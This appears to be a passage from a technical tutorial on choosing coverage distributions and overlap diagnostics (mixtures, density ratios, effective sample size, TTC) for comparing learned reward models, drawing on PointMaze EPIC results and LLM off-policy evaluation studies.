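Uniform coverage requires no knowledge of any policy, and in a finite space it gives every policy a finite $K$. But $K$ can reach 40,000 in the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, mostly because uniform coverage puts weight on impossible transitions. An analyst who can run the environment can avoid this by drawing only the state and action uniformly and sampling the next state from the environment, as Gleave and colleagues did in a small grid. The next state then has the same conditional distribution under $\mathcal{D}$ as under any policy, so that distribution cancels from the density ratio and $K$ is at most $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, which is 400 here.

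A uniform distribution can be wasteful, because coverability, the smallest $K$ that one distribution can achieve for a whole class of policies, is often far smaller than the number of state-action pairs. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an Atari game, which has an enormous number of possible screen images but only a few internal states that determine what happens. The smallest achievable $K$ depends on the number of internal states. A uniform distribution over images would put almost all its probability on static that the game never displays.

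Text is a more extreme case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a policy that always gives the same answer has a $K$ of about $10^{470}$. Suppose that at each step 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens would continue the text sensibly. A uniform draw then has about a 1 in $10^{170}$ chance of being sensible throughout. A distance computed on uniform draws therefore compares the two models only on random strings. No deployed policy produces such strings and neither model was trained on them, so both evaluation overlap and training overlap fail.

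In continuous spaces, "uniform" also depends on the choice of coordinates. A distribution uniform over a car's speed puts 25% of its weight on the top quarter of the speed range, while one uniform over kinetic energy puts 44% there.

### On-policy coverage and its circularity

Sampling from a policy gives $K = 1$ for that policy, however large the space, but does not bound $K$ for any other policy. In the rare-action example, the original $\mathcal{D}$ could be an on-policy sample from the model before training. $K$ would then be 1 for that model and 5,000 for the trained one.

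A regret claim requires coverage of the policies optimised for each reward model, but producing those policies takes the training runs that the comparison was meant to replace. Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute the concentrability coefficient exactly from data, because its definition refers to an unknown optimal policy. Comparing two reward models involves two unknown policies, one for each model.

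In reward-free exploration, an agent explores before anyone has specified a reward and tries to reach everything that some policy could reach. The data then cover the best policy for any reward, but the agent has to collect more data than it would for a single known reward.

### The mixture bound

Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ pools $n$ policies, with weights $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that add up to 1:

$$\mathcal{D}(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, d_{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

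Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\mathcal{D}(s,a)$ is at least as large as any single term $c_i\, d_{\pi_i}(s,a)$. Dividing gives

$$\frac{d_{\pi_i}(s,a)}{\mathcal{D}(s,a)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c_i}$$

A policy with a weight of 0.2 therefore has $K$ at most 5 and $C$ at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$, regardless of the size of the space or what the other components do. The mixture can be sampled by picking a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities equal to the weights, and following it to the end.

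In the rare-action example, take an equal mixture of the original $\mathcal{D}$ and the trained policy. The probability of $x$ rises from 0.0001 to about 0.25, and the trained policy's $K$ falls from 5,000 to just under 2. The root-mean-square difference between the two reward models rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so the disagreement is now impossible to overlook. (The true gap in the policy's mean score is also 0.5.)

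The bound also applies to a policy outside the mixture if its occupancy is a weighted average of the components' occupancies. If that occupancy is $\sum_i b_i\, d_{\pi_i}$ with every $b_i \ge 0$, then the policy's $K$ is at most the largest $b_i/c_i$.

In some environments, a few well-chosen policies cover all the others. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) studies environments in which every policy's state distribution at a given time step is a linear combination of $m$ fixed functions. There are then $m$ policies whose state distributions can be combined, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to give any other policy's. The combination can't exceed the sum of the $m$ distributions, which is $m$ times their equal mixture, so every policy's density ratio over states relative to that mixture is at most $m$. Few analysts will know $m$ for a real task, but the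 result is a reason to build the mixture from policies that behave differently from one another.

| Choice of $\mathcal{D}$ | What it covers | What it wastes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every policy, with a $K$ that grows with the space | Weight on transitions that no policy makes | Small regions, in any sample of realistic size |
| On-policy | The sampled policy, with $K = 1$ | Nothing, for that policy | Whatever that policy doesn't do |
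| Mixture | Each included policy, with $K \le 1/c$ | For any one policy, some of the weight on the others | Whatever none of the included policies does |

### PointMaze: three kinds of coverage

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of coverage distribution matters in PointMaze, where a simulated point mass has to steer around a wall to reach a goal. They computed EPIC distances under three distributions. One came from a policy that acted at random and another from an expert policy trained on the true reward. The third, called Mix, came from runs that had a 5% chance of switching between these two policies at each step.

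The table gives the distance from the true reward to four learned rewards and, in the final row, to a handmade reward called Mirage. Regress is a network fitted to the true reward's values, and Preferences is a network fitted to synthetic comparisons. The other two learned rewards come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a "generator" policy to imitate them. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other depends on both state and action. Distances are multiplied by 1,000. Returns are averages over nine policies trained from scratch on each reward and scored by the true reward.

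| Reward | Random | Expert | Mix | Return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Under EPIC, the four learned rewards have the same ranking in every column, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. EPIC was less sensitive to the coverage distribution than the two alternatives in the study. With random coverage, it placed the state-only AIRL reward 8 times as far from the true reward as the Preferences reward, and with expert coverage, 5 times as far. The ratio fell from 96 to 2 for NPEC, which searches for the closest equivalent version of a reward, and from 22 to 1.5 for a simple correlation of episode returns.

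This is a fairly easy test of stability. The distances for the two good rewards and the two bad ones differ by at least a factor of five in every column, so only a very poor $\mathcal{D}$ would mix them up. The result doesn't show that EPIC would consistently rank two rewards whose distances were 0.035 and 0.040.

### The Mirage reward

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, the mirage, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make reward distances fail. The mirage is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. The random policy rarely gets there, and the expert is even less likely to because the mirage isn't on the way to the goal.

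Under random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Under expert coverage, its distance from the true reward is the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Only under Mix coverage was Mirage's distance, 0.397, large enough to show the problem.

The 95% interval for the random-coverage estimate ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, a tenfold range, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. An interval that wide suggests that a few rare samples account for most of the estimate. There was no such warning sign under expert coverage, because even the top of the interval was only 0.00009.

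The mixture bound doesn't explain Mix's success, because Mix alternates between the expert and random policies within a run. The expert can get the agent around the wall, and the random policy can then move it off the path into states that neither would normally reach alone. A pool of separate random and expert runs would visit the mirage less often than the random policy does, so it would probably have missed the problem too. The $1/c$ guarantee also doesn't apply to Mix. An agent under the expert's control has only about an 8% chance of staying under it for the next 50 steps, so long stretches of pure expert behaviour are rare.

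A pooled mixture would probably have caught Mirage if it had included a policy trained on Mirage, which presumably heads for the mirage.

### Poor coverage

Gleave and colleagues also tried four distributions that they expected to work badly. The Shuffled distribution draws states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's runs. Ind draws every coordinate of the state and next state from a normal distribution, so it is broad but includes many physically impossible transitions. Jail confines the random policy to a small square that excludes the goal. The fourth comes from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal. Distances are again multiplied by 1,000.

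| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The study's figures show that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under two of these distributions, Jail and the wrong corner, although its text reports a change under only one. In Jail, Regress has a distance of 0.705, almost exactly what two uncorrelated rewards would have, even though it trains nearly perfect policies. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that the network's small errors outweigh that variation.

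Ind is the closest thing here to uniform coverage. It keeps the ranking but shrinks the differences, so the worst learned reward is only 1.6 times as far away as the best, compared with 22 times under random coverage. It also misses Mirage completely. A broad distribution can still fail if it spreads its samples so thinly that almost none land near the mirage.

### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

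The AIRL rewards show a different weakness of on-policy coverage. Their generator policies, trained alongside them, had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the generators' transitions but failed on the different transitions made by an untrained policy.

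McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this kind of failure in rewards learned from preferences. In their experiments, a "sampler" policy trained on the reward while the reward was still being learned, and supplied the behaviour for labelling. They then froze the reward and trained a "relearner" policy on it from scratch. All labels were synthetic, so they could score both policies with the true reward.

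In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of 1 to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer sampler training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled behaviour was already good, whereas with 1 million it ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and guided untrained policies poorly. If so, a $\mathcal{D}$ sampled from the finished policy would omit the states where the reward fails.

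The "stay inside" task is easier to inspect. It is a 20-by-20 grid divided in half by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The samplers stayed there, so the reward model learned little about the outer half and sometimes gave it spuriously high scores. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was an average over five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging barely changed the samplers' performance, so evaluating only the samplers couldn't have shown the benefit.

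McKinney and colleagues also computed EPIC distances from the true reward, using a uniform distribution over possible transitions and an expert distribution with some added randomness. In a smaller grid, the distances began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did not get worse.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The PointMaze results (2020) and the relearning results (2023) both come from small simulated tasks, and the learned rewards in PointMaze were networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. More recent methods also assess a reward without training a policy on it, but they still depend on coverage.

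TAC, a measure from 2025, checks whether a reward ranks trajectories in the same order as a reference. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to avoid training policies. The paper calls TAC a strong measure of alignment for a "sufficiently large and diverse set of evaluation trajectories", which is a coverage condition.

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called PPAC that needs neither a true reward nor a policy trained on the candidate reward. Given pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, the method imitates the policy behind the rejected ones, then shifts it step by step towards the preferred behaviour. In theory, each policy in this sequence is better than the one before, provided that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy. The PPAC score is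 the rank correlation between this order and the order of the policies' returns under the candidate reward.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a grid task in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door. The true reward and a shaped copy both scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant square lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. TAC gave all four rewards a perfect 1. Results in HalfCheetah were similar. Wang and colleagues caution that a high score is good evidence only within the coverage of the supplied trajectories. A reward like Mirage could score perfectly, because a chain of policies from mediocre to expert may never go near the mirage. The chain could still supply a mixture with intermediate policies that nobody had to train on a reward.

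Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, address the circularity more directly by predicting the policy that training would produce. Suppose that training maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that a developer already has policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, trained in this way on rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and that a new reward equals $\alpha_1 r_1 + \alpha_2 r_2$. Substituting it into the formula gives

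$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_1} \left(\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_2}$$

If $\pi_1$ doubles the probability of a response, $\pi_2$ triples it, and both weights are 0.5, the predicted policy multiplies that probability by $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ before rescaling. PoEM estimates the weights by regression on a small calibration set of scored responses, then approximates the formula by applying it one token at a time.

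Few new rewards are exact combinations of old ones, so PoEM also computes how much of the new reward's variation the existing policies explain on held-out calibration responses. In tests that predicted each trained policy from the others, 23 of the 50 predictions were well covered by this measure. Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half of the reward gained by real training and is no closer to the trained policy than the reference model is. Three of the 23 well-covered predictions failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. The language models in these tests had only 0.6 billion parameters.

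A predicted policy takes little compute and can stand in for a mixture component that doesn't exist yet, but it is least reliable where a reward comparison needs it most. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that training may exploit rare high-scoring responses that the calibration set lacks, and that the prediction can then fail even with a good coverage score. The rare action $x$ is the kind of response that would probably be missing from a small calibration set.

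### A recipe for the mixture

Mixtures look like the best default, because an analyst can choose how well they cover each policy in the claim. For a regret claim about two reward models, the mixture should include:

- a policy optimised for each model, or the best available stand-in, such as a short training run or a PoEM prediction;
- the reference policy that training starts from;
- intermediate checkpoints, since a new policy has to pass through the states that tripped up the relearners;
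- exploratory behaviour, including runs that switch between policies partway, as Mix did.

The weights follow from the mixture bound. If the two models' mean absolute difference over the whole mixture is $m$, the gap in mean score for a policy with weight $c$ is at most $m/c$. With $m = 0.02$ and a tolerance of 0.1, any policy in the claim needs a weight of at least 0.2. The analyst should fix the weights before looking at the distances, since it is always possible to shrink the pooled distance by giving more weight to components on which the models agree. One reasonable allocation would be:

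| Component | Weight | Largest possible $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy optimised for model 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Policy optimised for model 2 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Reference policy | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Checkpoints from both training runs, as a group | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Exploratory runs | 0.10 | 10 |

Policies that behave almost identically should share a single weight in the mixture. Suppose 99 of 100 policies behave identically and the other does something entirely different. With equal weights, the other policy has a $K$ of 100. Splitting the weight equally between the group and the other policy gives every policy a $K$ of 2. This is the best possible here, because in the coverability sum given earlier the 99 identical policies together contribute 1 and the other policy contributes 1. A distribution proportional to the terms of that sum always achieves the minimum $K$, but computing it requires every policy's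 occupancy, so grouping similar policies is the practical substitute.

An analyst can draw 1,000 samples from each component, whatever their weights, and apply the weights when averaging. Components with low weights then still get precise estimates.

### Reporting each component as well as the pool

A pooled distance can hide a large disagreement in a small component. If two models differ by 1 on 40% of the samples from a component with weight 0.05, and agree everywhere else, the pooled mean difference is only 0.02.

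Correlations can be even more misleading. Adding a weak policy to a mixture can make two reward models appear to agree, as the easy states did in the earlier four-state example. Suppose both models give a bad policy an average score of 0 and a good policy an average of 10, but within each policy's samples their scores are unrelated and have a variance of 1. In an equal mixture of the two policies, the correlation is 0.96 and the Pearson distance is 0.14. Within either policy's samples, the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71.

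The pooled distance is still needed because the within-component distances can miss a disagreement about which policy is better. Suppose the two models' scores differ only by a constant within each component, but on average model 1 scores policy A higher than policy B by 1, and model 2 scores B higher than A by 1. If the scores have a variance of 1 within each component, both within-component distances are zero and the pooled distance is 0.45. A table of each component's mean score under each model, on a common scale, would show the reversal.

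These comparisons only work if the analyst canonicalises each reward once and uses the result for every component. In PointMaze, the distributions that EPIC used for canonicalisation changed along with $\mathcal{D}$, so the differences between columns reflect both changes. For language models, the analyst should similarly subtract the same baseline for each prompt in every component, because subtracting each component's own average would erase the difference between policies.

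### What the mixture still misses

Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward model, including training a policy on it, can only predict what happens on transitions the test visits. A policy trained longer, or with a stronger algorithm, may find a high-scoring region that no component of the mixture reached. For example, if a short training run on Mirage never reached the mirage, adding the resulting policy to the mixture wouldn't help. Different random seeds can also lead to different behaviour, as they did for the relearners, so one optimised policy per model may not be representative.

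A sample from a mixture can miss behavior that an included policy rarely produces, whatever that policy's weight in the mixture. Even with good coverage, comparing the two reward models can't reveal an error they share.

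## Checking overlap before trusting the number

The mixture bound covers only the policies in the mixture, which may not include the target policy. Training may have continued since the analyst built $\mathcal{D}$, or someone else may have computed the distance on their own dataset. The analyst then has to measure the overlap between $\mathcal{D}$ and the target policy.

An evaluator who can run the target policy should first score its output with both reward models, as described earlier. The checks below help decide whether a number computed on $\mathcal{D}$ also applies to the policy. They are listed in the order to run them, and each needs either the policy's probabilities or a sample of its behaviour.

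### Density ratios

Most of the checks use the density ratio $w$, which can be exact for language models. The analyst feeds a finished response back into each model and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the policy and $\mathcal{D}$ share the same prompts, the prompt probabilities cancel:

$$\log w(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \mathcal{D}(y \mid x)$$

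If $\mathcal{D}$ is a mixture, its probability for a response is the weighted sum of the components' probabilities, so each component's probability must be computed for every response, including those sampled from other components. These probabilities must also be computed under the settings used for sampling, because changing the temperature changes all of them and discarding unlikely tokens sets some to zero.

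When exact probabilities are unavailable, as they are for human-written answers, users' prompts and most states in a long task, the analyst can train a classifier to tell samples of $\mathcal{D}$ from samples of the policy. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its predicted probability $p$ that a sample came from the policy gives the ratio $w = p/(1-p)$, as before. Large ratios estimated this way are unreliable, because predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 mean ratios of 99 and 999, and telling those predictions apart takes thousands of samples.

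Computing exact ratios on samples from the policy, as well as on samples from $\mathcal{D}$, is useful because the average ratio over the policy's samples is $C^2$. In the rare-action example, about 50 of 100 policy samples would be $x$, each with a ratio of 5,000. The average would be about 2,500, and its square root is the correct $C$ of 50. A hundred samples from $\mathcal{D}$ would almost never include $x$, and so would miss its large ratio.

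The average ratio is less reliable for long responses, where a few extreme samples dominate it. The average log-ratio, which estimates the KL divergence, is steadier. In the example with 500 word choices, 100 policy samples would give a KL estimate of about 10 nats, give or take 0.4, which is enough to show poor overlap.

### Largest weight, mean weight and effective sample size

An analyst who has only a sample from $\mathcal{D}$ can apply the earlier change of measure to it and average $w\Delta$ over the draws. This is called importance weighting, and the ratios are then called weights. Three summaries of the weights are useful:

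- The largest weight's share of the total shows whether a single draw determines the answer.
- The mean weight should be close to 1, because the average of $w$ under $\mathcal{D}$ is exactly 1 when $\mathcal{D}$ covers everything the policy does.
- The effective sample size (ESS) estimates how many draws from the policy itself would be as informative as the weighted sample.

For $n$ draws with weights $w_i$, the usual formula is

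$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Equal weights give an ESS of $n$, and a single dominant weight gives an ESS near 1. In a large enough sample, $\mathrm{ESS}/n$ approaches $1/C^2$. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) states the sample size needed for accurate weighting in terms of the chi-squared divergence plus 1, which is $C^2$. For the rare-action policy, $1/C^2$ is 0.04%, so 250,000 draws from $\mathcal{D}$ are equivalent to about 100 draws from the policy.

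Samples of realistic size give a very different impression. In the example, the policy produces every response other than $x$ half as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does, so each of these responses has a weight of 0.5. The true gap in mean score is 0.5.

| Sample from $\mathcal{D}$ | Chance | Mean weight | Largest weight's share | ESS | Estimated gap, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 draws, no $x$ | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 |
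| 1,000 draws, $x$ once | 9% | 5.5 | 91% | 1.2 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 draws, $x$ once | 37% | 1.0 | 50% | 4 | 0.5 |

The most likely sample of 1,000 has an ESS of 100%, even though half of what the policy does is missing from it. The mean weight of 0.5 reveals the problem and its size. However, many analysts self-normalise by dividing every weight by the mean weight. They have to do this when they know the probabilities only up to a constant, and it often makes estimates more stable. Here it turns every 0.5 into 1, as if the policy were identical to $\mathcal{D}$, so the analyst should record the mean weight before normalising.

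The last row shows why checking the mean weight isn't enough either. One draw of $x$ among 10,000 happens to bring the mean to 1 and make the estimate correct, but the ESS is 4, and another sample of the same size could easily contain $x$ twice or not at all.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) runs both checks alongside confidence intervals. In the first row, the gap's confidence interval would have zero width, so two of the three checks would pass.

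### How many draws the mean weight needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a theoretical basis for checking the mean weight. They prove that importance weighting needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws when the log-ratio varies little across the policy's samples. They show that a much smaller sample fails by using it to estimate the average of a function that equals 1 everywhere. That estimate is the mean weight, and with too few draws it is probably well below 1.

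They also show how self-normalised estimates fail. A small sample contains only responses with low ratios. If a function is 1 on those responses and 0 on responses with high ratios, its estimated mean is 1 whatever the true mean is. In the first row of the table, for example, the self-normalised estimate of how often the policy avoids $x$ is 100%, but the true rate is 50%.

The rule gives about 22,000 draws for a KL divergence of 10 nats. In the word-choice example, an estimate based on the variance of the weights would be over 300 million, though Chatterjee and Diaconis note that variance often overstates the requirement. But $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ can also be far too low. It is only 50 for the rare-action policy, because the log-ratio there is far from steady, at 8.5 for $x$ and −0.7 everywhere else. A sample much smaller than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a reason to stop, but a larger one may still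 be too small.

More draws also help to separate the two kinds of violation, because the mean weight eventually reaches 1 if the violation is practical but settles below 1 if it is structural. For example, if $\mathcal{D}$ contains no answers over 500 tokens and 30% of the policy's answers are longer than that, the mean weight converges to 0.70.

Small gaps in coverage are harder to see. If the policy spends 1% of its time on cases missing from the sample, the mean weight is 0.99, which few people would question. But if the reward models differ by 10 in those cases, their average difference still shifts by 0.1.

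In tasks with many steps, one check over the whole dataset can miss a problem that develops late. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a simulation study of treatments that change over time, recommends checking the weights separately at each time point because the set of patients still at risk changes. It lists a mean far from 1 among the warning signs for stabilised weights, which are scaled to average about 1. An agent's occupancy can likewise match $\mathcal{D}$ for ten steps but drift away from it by the fiftieth.

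### Flaws in the ESS formula

The failure in the first row can also occur outside the toy example. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the usual formula for effective sample size back to a 1992 report. The original definition compares the variance of an average over direct samples from the target with the variance of the weighted estimate. Deriving the usual formula from this definition requires ignoring the bias of the self-normalised estimate, making two Taylor approximations and dropping the quantity being averaged.

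Dropping that quantity matters for reward comparisons. If two reward models differ by exactly 0.3 on every response, the self-normalised estimate is 0.3 even when the ESS is 1. If they differ only at $x$, the estimate can be zero even when the ESS is 1,000. Elvira and colleagues also note that the formula never falls below 1, so it can't indicate that an estimate has infinite variance, and that it doesn't depend on where the samples lie. Some algorithms redraw samples in proportion to their weights and then make the weights equal, which gives an ESS of $n$ even if all $n$ samples are copies of the same bad sample.

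*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a medical study, weights patients who had a blood test so that they represent everyone tested for respiratory viruses. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the effective sample size (ESS) was 645 out of 1,767, or 36.5%, which many analysts would accept. But 626 episodes had an estimated chance of measurement below 1%, and the only three that were measured had to represent all 626.

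A mixture also needs a check that its components differ. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that several sampling distributions can cover the same region and still give balanced weights. It proposes an effective number of proposals, which discounts components whose weighted samples resemble one another. A mixture of ten training checkpoints that behave alike would count as little more than one proposal.

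### Checks that start from the policy's samples

A sample from $\mathcal{D}$ can't include what $\mathcal{D}$ lacks, so the next two checks look at samples from the policy.

The classifier used to estimate ratios can also test overlap. With equal numbers of samples from each source, 50% accuracy on held-out samples means the classifier can't tell the sources apart. The bound from D'Amour and colleagues implies that high accuracy proves overlap is poor, but modest accuracy is weak evidence either way.

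Accuracy is more informative when the difference between the reward models is bounded. If the best possible classifier has accuracy $a$ and $\Delta$ always lies in a range of width $R$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta]\big| \;\le\; (2a-1)\,R$$

At 55% accuracy, the average difference can shift by at most a tenth of its range when we move from $\mathcal{D}$ to the policy. At 75%, it can shift by up to half its range, as it does in the rare-action example. These limits assume that $a$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, and a weak classifier understates it. One way to check the classifier is to insert a known change, such as a fixed phrase, into some of the policy's samples and confirm that the classifier detects it. Reading the samples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the policy is often more useful than knowing the accuracy.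 In the rare-action example, these samples would all be $x$.

The neighbour check asks what share of the policy's samples have nothing similar in $\mathcal{D}$:

1. Convert every response to a vector with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together.
2. Set aside part of the sample from $\mathcal{D}$, and measure the distance from each held-out response to its nearest neighbour in the rest.
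3. Take the 95th percentile of those distances as the cut-off for "close".
4. Find the share of policy samples whose nearest neighbour in $\mathcal{D}$ is further away than the cut-off.

If the policy matched $\mathcal{D}$, about 5% of its samples would exceed the cut-off. In the rare-action example, about 52% exceed it if $x$ is unlike anything else. But if $x$ is a common answer with the word "not" added, a general embedding may place it right beside the original, and the check would then miss it. The reward models' internal features are a better choice because they contain everything the scores depend on.

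A quicker version uses only the scores. The analyst counts the policy samples that either model scores above or below everything in $\mathcal{D}$. Training pushes policies towards high scores, so the top of the range is the natural place to look.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

The clearest evidence on how these checks work for language models comes from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They wanted to estimate how good a policy's responses are by using responses that another policy had already written. Their data came from 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt:

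- The logging policy, whose responses they reweighted, was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt.
- The clone was the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- The larger model was Llama 3.1 405B.
- The modified-prompt policy was the 70B model with an unusual system prompt.
- The unhelpful policy had instructions to confuse and mislead.

GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, scored all the responses. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated its scores using a fraction of the reference scores from GPT-5.

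With raw weights, the effective sample size (ESS) was below 1% for all three policies that differed from the logging policy. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights by replacing them with smoother ones that depend only on the cheap judge's score, scaled to average 1. This raised the ESS to between 82% and 95%, but the stabilised estimates put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, no better than chance. Scoring fresh responses from each policy got 92% of pairs right, which is the closer comparison, and 94% with an adjustment for response length.

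The ESS was high partly because the method's default setting caps the variance of the stabilised weights at 1. Weights with a mean of 1 and a variance of at most 1 always have an ESS of at least 50% of the sample size, however poor the overlap. Nearly equal weights also keep every estimate close to the logging policy's average, which leaves little difference between the estimates to rank them by. Normalisation fixed the mean weight at 1, so a mean below 1, the other sign of poor overlap, could not appear.

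The estimates looked reasonable by one measure. With the unhelpful policy left out, their typical error was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.022 for fresh responses. This is probably because the remaining policies were so similar in quality that guessing the same value for all of them was nearly right.

The clone exposed a second problem. Its density ratios should all have been 1, with an ESS of 100%, but the raw ESS was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect inconsistencies in how the hosting service computed log-probabilities. Small errors would be enough to cause this. If the errors in a response's total log-probability are normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats would produce that ESS. In a 300-token response, this amounts to independent errors of 0.07 nats per token. Comparing a policy with itself is therefore a good first test of any pipeline that computes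 density ratios.

### Coverage-limited efficiency

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error of importance weighting, which they call the coverage-limited efficiency bound. Let $T$ be a region where the target policy spends much of its time. The target policy has probability $\alpha$ of landing in $T$, and the logging policy has probability $\beta$. With $n$ logged responses,

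$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt n} \times \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta} \times \sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}$$

The first factor is ordinary sampling noise, where $\sigma_T$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any given response in $T$.

The second is the coverage penalty. Only a fraction $\beta$ of the logged responses fall in $T$, and their weights average $\alpha/\beta$, so the mean squared weight is at least $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2 = \alpha^2/\beta$. If 90% of the target policy's responses fall in $T$ but only 1% of the logging policy's do, the mean squared weight is at least 81. The penalty is the square root of this, at least 9, and offsetting it takes at least 81 times as many responses.

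The third is the shape mismatch, which depends on $\chi^2_T$, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions within $T$. It is large if both policies put probability on $T$ but concentrate it on different responses there.

To estimate $\beta$, Landesberg and Narayan define target-typicality coverage (TTC). They measure each response's surprisal under the target policy as its average negative log-probability per token. They set a cut-off that 90% of the target policy's own responses fall below, so $\alpha = 0.9$. TTC is the share of logged responses below the same cut-off. A target policy identical to the logging policy should have a TTC of 0.90.

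The table gives their results. The last two columns split their overall inflation factor into a coverage penalty and a shape mismatch, assuming that it is the product of the two.

| Target policy | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | TTC | Inflation factor | Coverage penalty | Shape mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.80 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.49 | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
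| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.19 | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.26 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

Offsetting an inflation factor of 24 takes about 570 times as many logged responses, and offsetting a factor of 61 takes about 3,700 times as many. Most of the inflation comes from shape mismatch, which TTC doesn't measure. Of the three policies that actually differed, the one with the modified prompt had the best TTC and the worst inflation factor.

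The rare-action policy shows how badly TTC can fail. A response with probability 0.5 has low surprisal under the policy, so the cut-off includes $x$ and 80% of the other responses. $\mathcal{D}$ produces those other responses just as the policy does, so TTC is 0.80, the coverage penalty is about 1, and the entire inflation factor of 50 comes from shape mismatch.

Landesberg and Narayan advise against importance weighting when TTC is below 0.70. They set this threshold for evaluations with about 5,000 prompts where the smallest difference that matters is about 0.02. In their benchmark, any threshold between 0.50 and 0.79 would have sorted the four policies the same way, so the result gives no particular reason to use 0.70 elsewhere. A low TTC is a good reason to reject a weighted estimate, but a high TTC is only weak evidence that the estimate can be trusted.

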